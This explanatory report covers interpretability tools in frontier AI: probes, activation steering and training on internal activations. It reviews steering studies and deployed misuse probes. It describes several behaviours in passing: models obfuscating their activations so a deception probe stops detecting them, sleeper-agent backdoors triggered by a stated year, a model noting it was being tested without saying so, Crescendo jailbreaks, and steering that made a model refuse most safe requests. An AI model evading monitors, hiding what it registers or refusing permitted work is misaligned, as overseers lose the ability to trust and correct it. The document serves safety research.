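# Whether interpretability enters production first as monitoring, steering or training

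## Three ways to use a model's internals, and what counts as production

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Developers can use its tools in three ways on large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They can watch a model's internal state for signs of trouble (monitoring), change that state while the model runs (steering), or let it influence how the model learns (training on internals). These uses were mostly confined to research papers until the mid-2020s, when frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models (chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), began to run such tools on working systems.

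Developers did not adopt all three uses at once, and the order matters because the uses differ in what they can damage. Monitoring doesn't change the model, and a steered model returns to normal when the steering stops. Training changes the model permanently and may stop the monitor from working.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which changes the list a little. These lists are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for each possible next token. The model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine what each layer does to a list. They are fixed once training ends, whereas the model computes new activations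 for every token.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as rich in information but, "as lists of raw numbers", opaque to a human reader. They are usable because, empirically, many concepts that a person would recognise correspond to a direction in the space of activations. A direction is another list of numbers of the same length, and the further an activation lies along it, the more strongly the concept is present. Researchers call the general claim the linear representation hypothesis. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), which treats steering as one more way of adapting a model, gives sentiment and language identity as simple examples of such concepts, and truthfulness and political ideology as complex ones.

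The weak form of the hypothesis holds that some features are approximately directions, and the strong form that all or nearly all of them are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates the two and lists ways that models depart from the hypothesis: directions change from one layer or language to another, and they are rarely exactly perpendicular. Steering often works even when the hypothesis holds only partly, because a developer who wants to detect or change one concept needs only that concept to be approximately a direction.

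"Linear" also covers several claims, and one can be true when another is false. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) distinguishes the claims that a simple classifier can read a concept from the activations, that moving the activations along a direction can change the output, and that the activations are a sum of such directions. Monitoring relies on the first claim and steering on the second. A classifier can succeed with a direction that accompanies a concept but plays no part in producing the answer, and moving the activations along that direction achieves little.

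### One vector, three uses

Suppose that activations had four numbers instead of several thousand, and that at some middle layer a model produced, for one token,

x = (2, 1, 1, 4).

The developer wants a direction that tracks deception. A common recipe is to collect activations while the model writes deceptive text and while it writes honest text, average each group and subtract. If the averages are (2, 2, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 1, 1), the difference is (1, 1, −1, 1), and dividing by its length, which is 2, gives

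w = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5).

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this recipe for "persona vectors", directions that track character traits, and notes that the same vector can be used both to monitor and to control a trait.

To monitor, the developer multiplies the matching numbers in w and x and adds up the results: w·x = 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 + 2 = 3. An activation of (1, 2, 3, 0), taken from an honest passage, scores 0. A probe is a small classifier built on a score like this. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version that averages w·x over all the tokens of a text, adds a constant b, uses the logistic function to convert the result to a value between 0 and 1, and compares that value with a threshold. With b = −2, the scores 3 and 0 become 0.73 and 0.12, so a threshold of 0.5 flags only the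 first. Here w came from subtracting averages, whereas Kramár and colleagues fit w and b to labelled examples, adjusting both until the probe's outputs match the labels as well as they can. The probe needs little extra computation because the model has to compute x anyway.

A flag has no effect on x. It triggers something outside the model, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes as automated safeguards or human review. The institute uses "monitoring" more broadly than this report does. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the typical monitor is a second frontier model that reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) calls this a black-box method. White-box monitoring inspects the activations directly. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wants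 more of it because capable models increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down.

To steer the model, the developer replaces x with x + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength of the change. With v = w and α = −3, the activation becomes (0.5, −0.5, 2.5, 2.5) and its probe score drops from 3 to 0. Every later layer works from the altered activation, so the output text may change too. The weights stay the same, so setting α back to zero restores the original model.

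The steering direction can differ from the probe's direction. Adding α times a steering direction v shifts the score of a probe with direction w by α(w·v). If both vectors have length one, the shift is the full α only when they point the same way. *From Weights to Activations* summarises a formal treatment by Park and colleagues, which gives separate, complementary definitions of a concept's direction, one tied to probing and one to steering. *Belief Dynamics* predicts that a well-trained classifier will line up with the concept's own direction where different concepts interfere little with each other.

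Directions for different concepts often interfere. Suppose u = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) tracks politeness. Steering lowers u·x from 4 to 2.5 because u and w are not at right angles (u·w = 0.5), so removing deception also removes some politeness. The strength of steering, α, is also hard to set. *Belief Dynamics* proposes a model in which α adds to a concept's log-odds, so the concept's probability follows an S-shaped curve. Starting from 50 per cent, one unit of log-odds raises the probability to 73 per cent, and a second raises it only to 88 per cent. In the paper's experiments, effects were roughly linear for small pushes and tapered off as the pushes grew.

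Training on internals uses the score to help set the model's weights. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model writes answers, each answer gets a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. For example, answer A might get 1.0 from the usual judge and have a deception score of 3, while answer B gets 0.9 and has a score of 0. Subtracting λ times the score, with λ = 0.1, leaves A with 0.7 and B with 0.9, so training now favours B, the answer whose activations scored lower for deception. After enough training, the model produces low-scoring activations on its own, and the developer could remove the probe.

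However, the activation (2, 1, 7, 4) differs from x only in its third entry and also scores 0. A model can therefore satisfy the penalty, and earn the same reward, either by no longer deceiving or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects the deception. Researchers call the second outcome obfuscation.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, uses the phrase for a wider family of techniques in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He includes the reward penalty above, in which the model receives only a number, with no information about how the probe computed it. A stronger variant adds the score to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and differentiates through the probe. The derivative of w·x with respect to x is w, so the gradient gives the exact direction in which to move the activations.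 Developers can also edit the activations during training, by adding a steering vector or deleting a direction, and let the weights adapt to the edit. With any of these methods, they may retrain the probe as the model changes.

Frontier developers do not usually train models this way. After a model has learned to predict text, the default is preference training, which judges outputs. People compare pairs of answers, or another AI model compares them against written principles. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer. RL then pushes the model towards answers that score well, usually with a KL penalty to keep it close to its starting behaviour. Where a task has a checkable result, such as code that must pass tests, a program can supply the reward instead. Nanda summed up the convention in February 2026: optimising behaviour is fine, optimising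 the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering) is bad, and "no one can be bothered with the internals".

### What counts as production

There are several stages between a first experiment and a product with a billion users. The first is research, often on small open models, where nobody outside the project depends on the result. The next is the audit, an investigation of a particular model that usually happens before release and ends once it has informed a decision. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a tool that translates activations into plain sentences, and it revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but had not written so.

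The next level after the audit is continuous monitoring of training runs and of the company's own use of its models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system of this kind, with activation probes as "Layer 0". The later layers are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by human responders. The highest level is use in the path that serves users, where a false alarm can leave a customer without an answer. Google reached this level with the misuse probes that Kramár and colleagues report in user-facing Gemini.

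Which use came first depends on the rung of this ladder. In research, reading came years before steering: Kramár and colleagues trace linear probes to Alain and Bengio in 2016, whereas the papers that *From Weights to Activations* cites for activation steering date from 2023. In audits, steering appeared early. In September 2025 Anthropic published tests in which it had steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress signs of awareness that it was being evaluated. Nanda used this work as the opening case of the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The Gemini paper appeared some months later, in January 2026, so someone who counted audits as production and used that paper to date the arrival of probes could conclude that steering came first.

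Even the strictest definition of production gives an odd result if a single use is enough, because it would count a demonstration. For about a day in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a frontier model steered towards an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge.

Production will therefore mean routine use by a frontier developer on models that it serves to users or runs at scale inside the company. This includes the two upper rungs and excludes audits and one-off demonstrations, because a tool in routine use has to keep working on whatever traffic arrives, at a tolerable cost and without too many false alarms. Investigators can still learn something from an audit tool that fails at all of that. Nanda regarded the interpretability work in Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents that accompany its releases, as "experimental and non-load-bearing". Internal use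 counts as production because a company's own agents can do real damage too, often with more access than a customer's.

Lindsey wants interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour "as it happens in training and deployment". A probe that runs during training still counts only as monitoring as long as its score isn't used in the reward, the loss or the selection of training data. If an engineer reads an alert and rewrites the task that triggered it, the internals have indirectly influenced the weights. Such cases border on training on internals, but they put far less pressure on the model than using the score in every update.

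### Is a reward model already a probe?

The definitions don't settle whether training with an ordinary reward model counts as training on internals, and the answer could change which of the three uses came first. In the comments on Nanda's post, in a discussion of how hard it would be to put probes into frontier training, one participant remarked that reward models with a linear output layer are "basically just a probe" on the final layer. If so, training on internals has been in production the longest, because OpenAI used such a reward model to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that it deployed in 2022.

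The remark is correct about form, because a reward model differs from the probe in the toy example only in the choice of layer and training data. Developers typically build one by taking a language model and replacing the part that predicts the next token with a single list of weights w. The network reads a prompt and an answer, produces a last-layer activation h, and returns the reward r = w·h + b. Training adjusts the model so that the difference between the rewards of two answers, passed through the logistic function, matches how often people prefer one to the other. A reward gap of 1 means that people are expected to prefer the higher-reward answer 73 per cent of the time.

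The difference is which model's activations are used to compute the score. The reward model is a separate network, and h is its own activation as it processes the finished text. It gets information about the internal state of the model in training only through that text. Suppose two models write the same sentence, one with a deception score of 3 and the other with a score of 0. The reward model gives both the same reward, but a probe on the two models would separate them. This extra information makes internal signals attractive in training, but people also fear that training on them will make them uninformative.

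A definition of "training on internals" loose enough to include reward models would include nearly everything else, even ordinary text prediction, because a language model's next-token probabilities are a function of its last-layer activations. The term is useful only if it requires the training signal to come from the activations of the model being trained, or from an edit to them, and to carry information that the model's output does not.

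The commenter also concluded from the comparison that training with a probe must be feasible for the large developers, and that years of reward models had done interpretability no great harm. The comparison gives some support to the first conclusion, since these developers routinely score answers with an extra network during RL, although a probe also needs access to the activations of the model that wrote the answer. It gives much less support to the second. RL against a reward model rewards the trained model for changing its text, and any effect on how it represents deception internally is incidental, whereas a penalty on w·x directly rewards it for changing those representations so that the probe no longer detects them. The history of reward models therefore offers little reassurance about training against probes. It would offer more if developers had attached the linear layer to the model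 they were training and rewarded it for its own activations, which would count as training on internals.

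## 2023 to 2025: steering is demonstrated first, then tested

In 2023, steering looked closer to becoming a product than monitoring or training on internals did. It takes a few lines of code and no training run, and it changes the output from the next token onwards. It is also easy to demonstrate, because the effect can be obvious without statistics, as when a steered model brings every conversation round to weddings. In 2024 and 2025, researchers went on to measure how steering affected a model's other abilities and how often it worked on individual inputs.

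### Building a vector from contrasting prompts

The simplest recipe needs only two prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, called it Activation Addition and tried it on several open models, including GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one until both have the same number of tokens.
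2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations that enter a chosen layer. Call them h₊ and h₋.
3. Subtract one from the other. Whatever the two prompts have in common largely cancels, and h₊ − h₋ remains.
4. Multiply the difference by a coefficient c, which sets the strength and was typically below 15.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as the chosen layer, add the vector at the first token positions, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

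Steering changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. Adding a vector for weddings at the sixth layer raised the share of continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The method needs no gradients and almost no data, so it runs on any machine that can run the model. Turner got several of the striking results within an hour of first using the method.

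The average effects were smaller than those in the showcase examples, each of which was the most compelling of three attempts. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, steering lowered the toxicity score of OPT, an open model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112, and that of Llama 3 from 0.114 to 0.108. Steering Llama 3 to continue negative film reviews positively raised the success rate from 42 to 67 per cent, but it also raised a measure of disfluency from 6.1 to 15.2.

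To check for side effects, Turner and colleagues had GPT-2-XL complete nearly 30,000 factual sentences with and without the wedding vector, and found a negligible difference. The test was easy to pass because the model had to supply only one missing word per sentence, and the method altered only some of the token positions. They did not test reasoning, where later studies found large losses.

A vector from one pair also picks up whatever else separates the two prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) reduces this noise by averaging the difference over hundreds of pairs. In a typical pair, both prompts contain the same two-option question, but one ends with the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the answer that doesn't. At run time the method adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt. Most of the later reliability studies tested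 this version, usually calling it CAA.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, started from reading. To find a direction for truthfulness, they placed statements in a template that asks the model how truthful each one is, and recorded the activation at the last token. They then took differences between pairs of activations and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Between 5 and 128 examples were typically enough. They called the result a reading vector and tried three ways of using it for control:

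- Add it to the activation or subtract it, as in R ± v.
- Add it with the sign of the existing score, which strengthens whatever is already there.
- Project it out, which removes exactly the amount of v that the activation contains.

The deception example from the previous section, where w = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), shows how subtraction and projection differ. The activation (2, 1, 1, 4) scores 3, so both projecting w out and subtracting 3w bring the score to 0. The honest activation (1, 2, 3, 0) already scores 0, so projection leaves it unchanged, but subtracting 3w lowers its score to −3.

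Zou and colleagues thought a fixed vector might be a weak form of control because it pushes every input the same way. Their alternative was to run each user's input under two opposing instructions and add the difference between the resulting activations, called a contrast vector. This worked considerably better but required extra computation for every input, which makes steering less appealing. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, their interventions raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points over the standard result. Detection did at least as well. When they ignored the model's own choice and picked the answer whose activation scored highest for truthfulness, average accuracy across three sizes of Llama 2 rose from 32 to about 60 per cent.

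### Steering by feature, and Golden Gate Claude

Both recipes require someone to think of a concept and write examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a catalogue of candidate directions without being told what to look for. It is a small network that a researcher trains on a model's activations, and it approximates each activation x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ.

Each d is the direction of one feature, b is a constant, and each f is a non-negative number that measures how active the feature is. In the version Anthropic described in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, the encoder computes f by taking a weighted sum of the entries of x, adding a constant and replacing any negative result with zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. People or language models then label a feature by reading the passages on which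 it is active.

To steer, the developer fixes one feature's activity at a chosen value c, a step called clamping, and leaves the others alone. If the part of x that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct goes back in as well, the new activation is

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x))dᵢ.

Clamping is ordinary steering with dᵢ as the vector and a strength that depends on the input. If a refusal feature is clamped to 12, the clamp adds 12 units of dᵢ when the feature is at 0 and 3 units when it is already at 9.

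Anthropic gave the first public demonstration of steering on a frontier model in May 2024, when it put Golden Gate Claude on its website. Its researchers had found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet and amplified one that was active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it would write one about a car longing to cross the bridge. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, posted a recipe from the model that ended with warm chocolate poured over the bridge.

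The model was online for 24 hours. Anthropic labelled it "a research demonstration only", and a notice on the screen warned users not to expect reasonable responses. The demonstration showed that feature steering worked in a large commercial model and that the company could serve a steered model to the public. But users came to see the bridge intrude on unrelated questions, which would be a fault in a normal product. In its announcement, Anthropic called the technique "a precise, surgical change" and suggested that the same approach could adjust features for dangerous code or deception. Those uses would require precision, which the demonstration did not test.

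### What steering costs

Five months later, Anthropic published such a test, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which covered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. The researchers steered each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20 and tested the model on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and PubMedQA, which has biomedical questions. Accuracy held up between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The limits were about the same for all 29 features.

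Sample outputs in the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* show the decline. Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked the model to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question while they turned up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". With the feature at 0, the model offered several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At 5, it gave one completion and commented that nursing has historically been a female profession. At 12, its output dropped the nurse and rambled ungrammatically about women in elementary teaching.

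Within the safe range, steering often had unintended effects as well as the intended one. Moving the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender-bias score by 10 per cent and its age-bias score by 13 per cent. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the choice of anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent and of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent. A feature about immigrants taking jobs raised the choice of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 per cent. Anthropic attributed part of this unpredictability to the feature labels, which describe the text that activates a feature and may not describe the effect of amplifying it.

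The study's one encouraging result was that turning up a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 reduced the age-bias score by 17 per cent and the disability-bias score by 7 per cent, without lowering accuracy on the same benchmark. But the study covered only 29 features and a handful of multiple-choice tests, and Anthropic concluded that steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

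A more demanding use is to make a model refuse dangerous requests. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, where most of them worked. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the output of the sixth layer, then asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. The model refused, and fewer than 100 features were active on two or more tokens of the refusal. They clamped these features one at a time on 250 other prompts, picked the one that raised refusals most consistently, and tested it clamped to 10 and 12.

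The table gives O'Brien and colleagues' results in per cent, along with those for a system prompt, a standing instruction to consider safety before answering. WildGuard is a collection of safe and unsafe requests, many of them disguised. Crescendo is an attack that works towards a forbidden answer over several turns. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| | Unmodified | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
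|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Safe requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0 | 67.2 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

At the higher setting the model refused nearly every unsafe request, but it also refused two thirds of the safe ones and lost more than half of its mathematical accuracy. Its exam scores fell because it gave wrong answers, and O'Brien and colleagues found no case where it refused an exam question. On MMLU, where guessing would score 25 per cent, it chose option C far more often than any other. The SAE's reconstruction errors don't explain the drop, because the method passes on the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

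They also tested whether the damage was specific to safety features. Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy could do even more damage, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, steering with a refusal feature raised refusals of unsafe requests from 60 to 80 per cent, but lowered accuracy from 68 to 59 per cent on MMLU and from 79 to 61 per cent on GSM8K. The main limitation is that the autoencoder was small and covered only one early layer. A larger one might find a refusal feature with fewer side effects.

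### Prompting, the cheaper rival

The system prompt in the table barely affected general ability, and on average it stopped Crescendo attacks slightly better than steering did. Steering did clearly better on the single-turn requests in WildGuard. Among the Crescendo topics, steering had a large lead only on instructions for a Molotov cocktail, the topic O'Brien and colleagues had used to find the feature. Those attacks succeeded 45 per cent of the time with the feature at 12, against 97 per cent with the system prompt. The prompt did better on three of the other four topics, usually by a wide margin.

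In 2023, prompting had looked weaker than steering. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that it was more flexible and took fewer resources than their method, but in their toxicity test a prompt raised OPT's toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.200 and made its text much less fluent. OPT was a text predictor that had not been trained to follow instructions. Once developers routinely gave models that training, a one-sentence instruction could do much of what steering had offered, without the need to access activations or search for the right layer and steering strength.

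Prompts have side effects too. Durmus and colleagues instructed Claude 3 Sonnet to hold various views on abortion, and its share of anti-abortion answers ranged from 13 to 83 per cent, a wider range than steering any single feature produced. The same instructions also changed its answers on immigration, of which 16 per cent were anti-immigration under a moderately pro-choice prompt and 51 per cent under a moderately anti-abortion one. The researchers judged that neither method was clearly better overall. In that case developers have reason to prefer prompts, because anyone can read and edit them.

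AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, systematically compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning, which means further training on examples. The task was to make two of Google's open Gemma models work a named concept into long, open-ended answers. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAE features did poorly. The benchmark also tested how well each method could detect a concept. Simple directions, such as a difference between two averages, were among the best at this, although they were not competitive for steering.

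Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later argued in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had underestimated SAEs, because success depends heavily on which feature is chosen and how it is labelled. With a supervised procedure for both steps, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. This is stronger evidence that SAE features can steer a model than that they are worth using, because the procedure needs labelled examples, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary, and fine-tuning had itself finished behind prompting.

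### Inputs that move the wrong way

A benchmark average does not show how steering affects a single user. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues applied CAA to 40 data sets of two-option questions, most of which covered a personality trait, an opinion or a potentially dangerous inclination. They steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they took the model's raw score for the answer that matched the behaviour, subtracted its score for the other answer, and fitted a straight line to this difference as a function of steering strength. A positive slope means steering works as intended.

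On several data sets the slope was negative for almost half of the questions, meaning that the vector made the intended answer less likely. Part of the variation between questions had a trivial cause, the label on the intended answer, but much of it remained unexplained. The model was easier to steer on one data set when the intended answer was labelled B, and on another when it was labelled A, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the data used to build the vectors.

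They then changed the surrounding instructions, for example by adding a system prompt that discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that had worked before mostly still worked, with somewhat weaker effects, and the ranking of data sets stayed similar (a correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen). A vector carried over best when the model behaved similarly under both instructions. This is a drawback for safety work, which usually aims to produce behaviour that a model doesn't already show.

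In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on Llama 2 7B with 36 data sets and looked for the cause. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of all questions, with the share ranging from 3 per cent on the best data set to 50 per cent on the worst. The average effect was positive for every prompt style they used to build the vectors.

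Their explanation is that the steering vector is an average of the differences in activations within each pair of training examples. If the differences all point roughly the same way, the average represents them well. But if half of them are (3, 0) and half are (−1, 0), the average is (1, 0), which pushes the second kind of input in the wrong direction. Braun and colleagues found that steering had a larger effect and moved fewer questions the wrong way when the individual differences agreed more closely with their average. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two answers formed separate clusters along the vector. A developer can check both properties before steering.

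Some behaviours may not have a single direction. Braun and colleagues built steering vectors from the same questions using different prompt styles. Some pairs of vectors were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), yet the vectors steered about equally well.

Both studies made small models choose between two answers, so their error rates don't carry over directly to open conversation in a frontier model. But the problem they identified is more serious for steering than for monitoring, because a steering vector alters every answer, including those it makes worse.

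### The 2026 tests

Later work has refined this picture but not overturned it. *SteerCheck* (2026) cites several studies from 2024 to 2026 in which steering vectors were brittle when prompts changed and varied across models and methods. The most useful new measurement comes from Raj (2026), who reversed the usual procedure in *How Far Can You Steer?* by fixing the acceptable damage in advance and then measuring how much steering was possible within that limit.

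The study covered four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gave 56 cases. For each case, Raj chose the layer where CAA worked best, then the strongest setting that kept drops in score on three general benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, allowing for statistical error. He then froze the setting and tested it on new questions.

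With a budget of 1 point, the best choice in 32 of the 56 cases was not to steer. Of the other 24 settings, only 9 both shifted the behaviour and stayed within budget on the new questions. With 3 points, 40 of 55 settings passed, and with 5 points, 43 of 56. The 1-point results may look worse than they are, because a few unlucky questions can put a setting over budget. Across all the chosen settings, steering changed the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12 percentage points on both old and new questions, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The directions therefore did affect the behaviour, but it was hard to use them without damaging something else.

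Steering often damaged abilities that the budget didn't cover. Under the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, which wasn't protected, fell by 10 percentage points on average. That is close to the 12.5 points Phi-3 Mini lost at the milder clamp in 2024. Raj used only 64 mathematics problems, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, so the average is more informative than any single result. A company whose customers use one model for tax questions, poetry and debugging can't put every ability on the protected list.

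Control also weakened when the models wrote freely. A separate language model graded the answers from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour. Steering moved sycophancy in the intended direction, from 2.29 unsteered to 1.35 when steered down and 2.77 when steered up. Hallucination scored 1.86 unsteered, and steering in either direction raised it to about 2.08. Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to stop writing when steered, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

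Steering's side effects may harm safety as well as competence. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) connects steering with a problem known from fine-tuning, in which a narrow change to a model makes it misbehave in unrelated situations.

### How one added vector does so much damage

A constant vector changes the model's activations even when the input doesn't require it. CAA adds the vector at every position after the prompt, so it is added 400 times during a 400-token solution to a math problem. Each new token also depends on the altered activations of the tokens before it, and an early mistake becomes part of the text the model continues from. Anthropic had steered the user's question along with the answer, and suspected that this had distorted how the model interpreted its instructions. The 2023 test on factual sentences avoided most of these problems because the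 model had to produce only one word.

The vector also overlaps with other concepts, as deception did with politeness in the earlier example. Some overlap is unavoidable because Phi-3 Mini's activations have 3,072 entries, so at most 3,072 directions can be mutually perpendicular, but the SAE of O'Brien and colleagues used 24,576. Overlap is only part of the explanation. Raj compared pairs of behaviours in 1,176 measurements, and the cosine between their vectors modestly predicted whether steering one would raise or lower the other (a correlation of 0.29). It barely predicted the size of the effect, which also depends on what later layers do with the altered activation.

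Strong steering also pushes activations outside the range that the later layers learned to handle. In the deception example, the average deceptive passage scored 3 and the average honest one 1. Adding 5w to (2, 1, 1, 4) gives (4.5, 3.5, −1.5, 6.5), which scores 8, far beyond either average. Anthropic described such states as possibly "ungrammatical" to the model. The activation also grows from a length of 4.7 to 8.8. Language models typically rescale an activation to a standard length before a layer uses it, so everything else in it, including the content of the question, shrinks to little more than half its former size. Raj found that the longer the added vector was relative to the typical activation, the worse the model became at predicting ordinary text, with a correlation of 0.82.

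No study here separates the three effects, and O'Brien and colleagues said they had measured the damage but had not explained its mechanism. Each effect suggests a remedy. Steering only when a classifier detects a need for it would leave the mathematics problem unaffected. Multiplying a feature's activity instead of adding to it would keep an absent concept at zero. Rotating an activation would preserve its size. In October 2024, Anthropic listed the first two among ideas it had not yet tried, and Raj cites a 2026 method that uses rotation.

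## 2024 to January 2026: probes go into service at Google and Anthropic

A probe has none of these side effects, but developers worried, mainly that on live traffic it might fail on text unlike its training examples or flag too many harmless requests. Between 2024 and January 2026, researchers made enough progress on both problems for Google and Anthropic to run probes on their users' prompts.

### From planted misbehaviour to risky conversations

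In 2024, Anthropic showed that a probe can work with very little data. Its researchers had earlier built "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a cue appears in the prompt, such as a statement that the year is 2024, and then do something harmful, such as writing code with a security hole. They made a probe by taking the difference between a model's activations on two one-line texts, in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. Neither text contained the cue or any code. Before the model had written anything, scores along the resulting direction separated prompts that would trigger the harmful behaviour from other prompts with an AUC of 0.993.

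The set-up probably made this easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953, which suggests that the planted behaviour had an unusually large effect on the activations. Anthropic suspected that planting the behaviour caused this, and left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show a similar effect. The first probes to reach users were built to detect misuse, meaning harmful requests from people, for which developers had far more training examples. Monitors for a model's own misbehaviour came into service later.

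McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to detect any conversation in which the model's answer could lead to significant harm, including ordinary requests for medical or investment advice. They applied the probes to layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. To create the training data, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent situations and write prompts about them in various tones, lengths and languages. At first, single words revealed the correct label too often, so they removed the examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort. They then tested the probes on six other data sets, five of them drawn from real text such as medical notes and conversations about mental health.

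The probes were compared with language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters that read the same text, some prompted for a judgement and others fine-tuned for the task. The best probes reached an average AUC above 0.91, about the same as monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using about a millionth of the computation. The largest prompted models did better. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of harmless cases, the best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones and the best language model 55 per cent, so neither was good enough to block users by itself. The probe caught far more at looser thresholds, which are acceptable if a flag leads only to a closer look.

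Adding just 32 labelled examples from the kind of traffic being monitored also improved the probes. With more examples they outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model, although McKenzie and colleagues gave the language models no such examples. The probe made some crude errors, such as rating a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers deleted the word "emergency". GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may partly have learned to reproduce its ratings of risk, though its labels agreed well with those of human checkers.

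### Why a probe costs so little

A probe reuses activations the model already computes, whereas a separate language model monitoring the same conversation has to process the text again through all its own layers. Kramár and colleagues note that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of the service. The simplest probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads.

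*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts the operations a linear probe needs on Gemma 3 27B. A probe that reads 4,096 numbers at each of 46 layers needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion weights, small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The ratio in the high-stakes study was larger partly because its probes read only one layer.

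Only the company running the model can make this saving. A company that buys access to Gemini or Claude through an API receives text, so it can't attach a probe and has to pay for a second model if it wants its own monitor.

### One harmful passage in a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to detect because they resemble legitimate security work, and both resemble ordinary programming. The probes read one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained them on only 3,175 examples, all short or made by joining short ones.

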